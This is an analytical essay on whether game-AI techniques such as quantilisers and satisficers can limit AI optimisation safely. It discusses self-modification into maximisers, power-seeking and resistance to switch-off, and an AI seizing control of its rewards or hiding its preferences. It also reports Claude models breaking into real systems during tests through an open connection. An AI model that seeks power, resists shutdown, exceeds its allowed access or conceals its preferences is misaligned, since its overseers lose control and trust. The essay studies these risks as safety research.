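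According to *When to use quantilization*, quantilising beats imitating humans only when some fairly common actions do much better than the average one. If the actions' proxy scores barely differ, departing from human behaviour adds risk for almost no gain.

### The case for borrowing from games

The argument that game methods can make AI safer has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A flawed proxy tends to do the most damage when an agent optimises it hardest.
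2. Game developers can adjust the limits on their agents in small steps and measure the effect.
3. An agent that copies people mostly does things whose results people already know.
4. Safety researchers can therefore adapt these methods to keep an agent's optimisation below the level at which serious damage begins.

The experiments with reward models support the first premise, at least for proxies that work well on ordinary behaviour. Wu and colleagues' work on Go supports the second, since changing one number lowered a program's rating roughly linearly by over 800 Elo. Maia and its successors support the third within chess. Some transfer has already happened, as the KL penalty that made a Hanabi program play more like people is also a standard part of language-model training.

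But the second premise supports the conclusion less than it seems to. An Elo rating measures how well an agent achieves its objective. If the objective is flawed, the equivalent measure is the proxy score, which is the only column in the table that a designer can normally see. A designer could reduce an agent's proxy score by exactly 10% and still not know whether the expected harm was 0 or 1,000.

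### Less skill, same objective

Critics can object that weakening an agent reduces its skill without correcting its objective. Suppose all of the top ten actions in the example do 1,000 units of harm. The 10% quantiliser then does as much harm as the maximiser, while an agent that copies people does a tenth as much. A weaker agent may also overlook dangers that its objective penalises. A delivery robot that plans only two steps ahead may drive into a dead end and block an ambulance, even if its objective includes a penalty for doing so.

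The best reply is that an objective doesn't have to be right everywhere if the agent avoids relying on the few places where it is badly wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses an agent that visits every available situation, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there. Suppose there are 100 situations with true rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1, and one with a true reward of 0 has a high observed reward. With a threshold of 0.9, at least ten situations qualify and at most one of them is misleading. The agent therefore gets a true reward of at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 on average, whereas a maximiser might choose the misleading one and get 0.

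This protection weakens quickly as errors become more common. With 25 false situations, the best threshold is 0.5, and the agent can count on only 0.25. Such a limit helps against a few isolated errors but not against an objective that is wrong about most of the actions it ranks highly.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that the objectives of advanced AI will be so badly wrong. The standard examples of faulty rewards often involve very simple agents, and language models understand much more of what people mean. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave moral reasons. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do when pursuing a score over a long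 task.

### Mistakes that can't be undone

If a chess engine deliberately gives away its queen, at worst it loses the game, and the players can start another. Outside a game, a deliberately random choice could do permanent damage.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilising to picking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. A single random pick is very likely to be safe, but most agents have to make many picks. In the 100-action example, an agent that copies people has a 63% chance of taking the harmful action at least once in 100 decisions. If that action is among the top ten, the 10% quantiliser has a 65% chance of taking it at least once in ten decisions.

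Developers can restrict which mistakes a deliberately limited agent makes. Dynamic scripting builds tactics only from rules that its developers wrote, and MadChess caps the size of each error. The equivalent for a quantiliser is a base distribution that contains no catastrophic actions. One participant in the discussion of *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers an unsafe training distribution a more serious problem than the statistical trade-off between safety and performance.

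Checking that a distribution is safe is much harder outside games. A chess developer can run 10,000 games overnight and count the blunders. Suppose an analyst has records of a million human decisions with no disasters. By a standard statistical rule, the true disaster rate could still be as high as three in a million, with 95% confidence. A quantiliser with q = 0.1% could raise that rate to three in a thousand. The analyst would need a thousand times as many records to rule out a rate above three in a million for the quantiliser.

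### Actions that leave the game

A chess program can only output chess moves, so it can't send an email or spend money, however badly its developers specify its objective. An AI agent with access to a computer can do both, and it can affect people and systems that have nothing to do with its task. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they got in through a connection left open by mistake.

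A designer can give an agent a boundary like the edge of a chessboard by restricting the actions available to it. For instance, an insulin controller could choose only from a short list of approved doses. This limits the damage from any single decision, but a series of permitted actions can still cause harm, as the slightly low doses did in Laidlaw and colleagues' simulation. Restricting actions also makes the agent less useful. People want software agents that can look things up, install programs and contact other services, and each of these abilities widens the boundary.

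The objection therefore applies much more to some agents than to others. Game methods transfer most easily to tasks where the agent chooses from a short, fixed list of actions and someone can check the result of each action.

### Can a satisficer remain one?

No legal chess move rewrites the program that plays it. An agent that can write software has more options. Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that satisficing is unstable for such an agent:

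1. A satisficer is content once its expected result reaches a certain level, such as nine paperclips.
2. Whatever plan would get it there, a maximiser following the same plan would do at least as well, because it never chooses an option with a lower expected result.
3. If the plan is complicated and rewriting its own program is simple, the easiest way to reach the level is to become a maximiser.
4. Unless its programmers have carefully ruled this out, people should assume that a satisficer is as dangerous as a maximiser.

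Steps 1 to 3 show that becoming a maximiser can be acceptable to a satisficer, but not that it is the only acceptable choice. A reader of Armstrong's post supplied a case in which it is the only one. Sally is a satisficer on a game show and needs an expected prize of at least nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine, or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she will accept the nine, so her expected prize before the toss is 8.5, whereas as a maximiser she would hold out for ten, which raises it to 9. She can therefore reach her required level only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

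Other readers replied that the problem comes from applying the level to the average. If Sally instead treats any prize above nine as worth nine, her expected value is 8.5 whether or not she holds out for ten, so she has no reason to change. An agent of this kind also refuses a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which Armstrong's version would accept because the average is ten. But such an agent still maximises the capped quantity, like Taylor and colleagues' agent that uses every resource to make sure of its 1,000 paperclips.

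Sally could also choose her whole plan before the toss. She would then plan to refuse the nine, without rewriting anything. In this case she acts as a maximiser would, but when several plans reach her level, she can still pick a safer one. Requiring the expected result to stay above the level forever creates a new problem, because the agent could shut off its sensors so that bad news never lowered its estimate.

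A satisficer that never modifies its own program could still build a separate maximiser, which might keep going after the satisficer had met its target. In reply, MIRI argued that maximising may be an effective way to satisfice but not necessarily to quantilise. If people hand a task to a maximiser once in a million decisions, a 10% quantiliser does so at most once in 100,000.

*Embedded Agency* points out that a quantiliser that improves itself or builds a new agent has no special reason to give the new version the same limit. MIRI's 1/q bound would offer little protection against this, because it covers only things that people rarely do. Programmers write optimising software every day, so a quantiliser that copies them could build a maximiser without doing anything unusual.

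### Power-seeking under many decision rules

A satisficer may also tend to use extreme means without becoming a maximiser. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved that many decision rules tend to keep options open. In their introductory example, Pac-Man can let a nearby ghost kill him, or stay alive and end up with a cherry or an apple. Assigning the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in different orders gives six possible goals.

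| Decision rule | Survival more likely | Death more likely | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise | 4 goals | 2 goals | – |
| Softmax choice | 4 goals | 2 goals | – |
| Minimise | 4 goals | 2 goals | – |
| Accept any outcome worth 3 or more | 2 goals | – | 4 goals |

More goals favour survival because two of the three outcomes require it. The proof generalises this count:

1. Take any goal under which the agent prefers the smaller set of outcomes, here death.
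2. Swap the value of death with the value of an outcome in the larger set. The agent now prefers the larger set.
3. If the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, there are n such swaps. Each leads to a different goal, and no two starting goals lead to the same one.
4. Among all the rearrangements of a goal, at least n times as many therefore favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

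An agent can favour staying switched on even if it doesn't maximise anything. Its choice only has to change when someone swaps the values assigned to different outcomes, a property Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability. They proved that satisficing has this property, as do softmax choice, taking the best of k random options, and quantilising from a uniform base distribution over outcomes. Being switched off usually leaves an agent with fewer possible outcomes than staying on, so most ways of rearranging the values favour staying on.

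How often a quantiliser lets people switch it off depends heavily on the assumed base distribution. Suppose that one of an agent's 100 options is to allow the switch-off, and that every ranking of the options is equally likely. A maximiser, a satisficer that picks at random among acceptable options, and a quantiliser with a uniform base distribution all choose that option 1% of the time on average. Now suppose that the base distribution comes from people who allow the switch-off half the time and spread their other choices evenly over the remaining 99 options. A quantiliser with q = 50% then allows it 50% of the time on average. Almost all of that increase comes from the human behaviour in the base distribution, since the milder decision rule made no difference when the distribution was uniform.

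An agent's tendencies also depend on its abilities. In the treasure-hunting game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent that leaves the first room can reach more outcomes. An older learning method called DQN explores too poorly to get out, so no change to its reward can make it leave. Cutting an agent's abilities can therefore remove a tendency that a gentler choice rule would leave in place, but it also makes the agent much less useful.

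Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't prove that people will build AI that seeks power over the world, and they describe their account of how trained agents acquire goals as speculation. Thorstad criticises an earlier version of the theorem, from 2021, but he expects many of his criticisms to apply to later versions. Wanting to stay switched on falls far short of wanting to disempower humanity. Most people find money useful, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. And even if most rearrangements of an agent's goal favour survival, we can infer little from this about the agent itself, because it acts on the goal it has.

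Thorstad also proposes a test of the counting argument, which replaces the single switched-off state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can enter this network, called Dreamland, but never leave it. With 900 such states and 99 other options, about 90% of rearranged goals would favour Dreamland. If the counting argument is sound, designers can easily prevent most agents from causing harm by adding a Dreamland. If agents would instead see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to what they would do.

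Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two. He concludes that, for agents that maximise expected utility, power is useful for a wide range of goals, but ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing its goals. The prediction that agents will pursue power becomes more informative when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. On this evidence, the theorem is a good reason not to rely on satisficing or random choice alone, but a poor basis for predicting what a particular agent will do.

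### Who can remove the limit?

Even a limit that works may not stay in place. In the 100-action example, a user can get a higher proxy score from a quantiliser by lowering q:

| q | Average proxy score | Largest possible expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.5 | 20 |
| 10% | 95.5 | 100 |
| 5% | 98 | 200 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,000 |

Going from 10% to 1% adds only 4.5 points to the score but multiplies the possible harm by ten, and the user sees only the score. *Embedded Agency* describes such a setting as a knob that seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the agent fails, perhaps suddenly.

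Competition strengthens the temptation to remove an agent's limit. Suppose two firms' agents bid for the same contracts, and the agent whose chosen action has the higher proxy score wins. If one firm uses a 10% quantiliser and the other a maximiser, the maximiser wins nine contests in ten and ties the other. If both use maximisers, every contest is a tie, so neither firm is better off than when both used quantilisers. Each firm still gains by dropping its limit, whatever the other does. The firms could agree to keep their limits, but each would need a way to check the other's setting.

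Game studios seldom have a reason to remove the limits on their agents, because their customers want an opponent they can beat. Limits are less secure where people gain from an agent's strength. Some online chess players, for example, secretly use full-strength engines against human opponents.

Anyone who controls the program can switch off a rule for choosing moves, but not the limits of a small network. A safety limit built into an agent's abilities is therefore harder to remove than one in its settings, but it is also harder to adjust and reduces the agent's usefulness more.

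### Satisfying cheap preferences

A 2026 proposal called satiation would change what an AI stands to gain from misbehaving, while leaving its abilities and decision rule alone. Training may give an AI unintended preferences that are easy to satisfy, such as wanting high marks from an automatic grader. Developers would satisfy these preferences nearly in full unless they caught the AI undermining their control. If it wanted a training update based on the highest reward, for example, they could calculate that update and never use the resulting model.

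Suppose an AI values the best outcome at 1 and getting caught at 0. If it normally receives something it values at 0.20, it gains by trying to seize control of its own rewards whenever its chance of success is above 20%. If developers instead give it something it values at 0.99, and it is 95% confident that they will keep doing so, it gains only when its chance is above 94%. This approach, called satiation, raises what an agent receives to the level it accepts, whereas satisficing lowers that level.

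A reader's example in the discussion of *When to use quantilization* shows how satiation can improve work as well as prevent misbehaviour. If schools pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores, every teacher has a reason to teach to the test. With a fixed bonus for reaching a pass mark, good teachers who care about real learning can ignore the test because they expect to earn the bonus anyway, though weak teachers still have a reason to game it. By the same reasoning, satiation should help most with an AI that also has a real tendency to be helpful.

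Satisfying the preference for reward could make some AIs behave worse. If most of an AI's behaviour comes from that preference and a small part from a wish for long-term power, the wish for power may have more influence once developers have satisfied the preference for reward. An AI might also put in less effort. The prospect of a higher reward may keep it working after its code has failed the tests ten times, and training it to persist could again make it harder to satisfy.

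Developers would also have to find out what the AI prefers. The proposal is to offer it choices between a guaranteed payment and a gamble on something better. In two trial conversations where the payments included donations to charity, a Claude model reluctantly chose in one and declined to choose in the other. It denied having such preferences in both. An AI might conceal its preferences because it expects disapproval, or it might doubt that the developers will keep their promise.

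Apart from those conversations, only argument supports satiation, and even its supporters regard it as a temporary measure. They would mainly use it to get more careful safety research from AIs that can't yet overpower their developers. In the example above, an AI with a 99% chance of successfully seizing control would still gain by trying, however reliably its developers had rewarded it.
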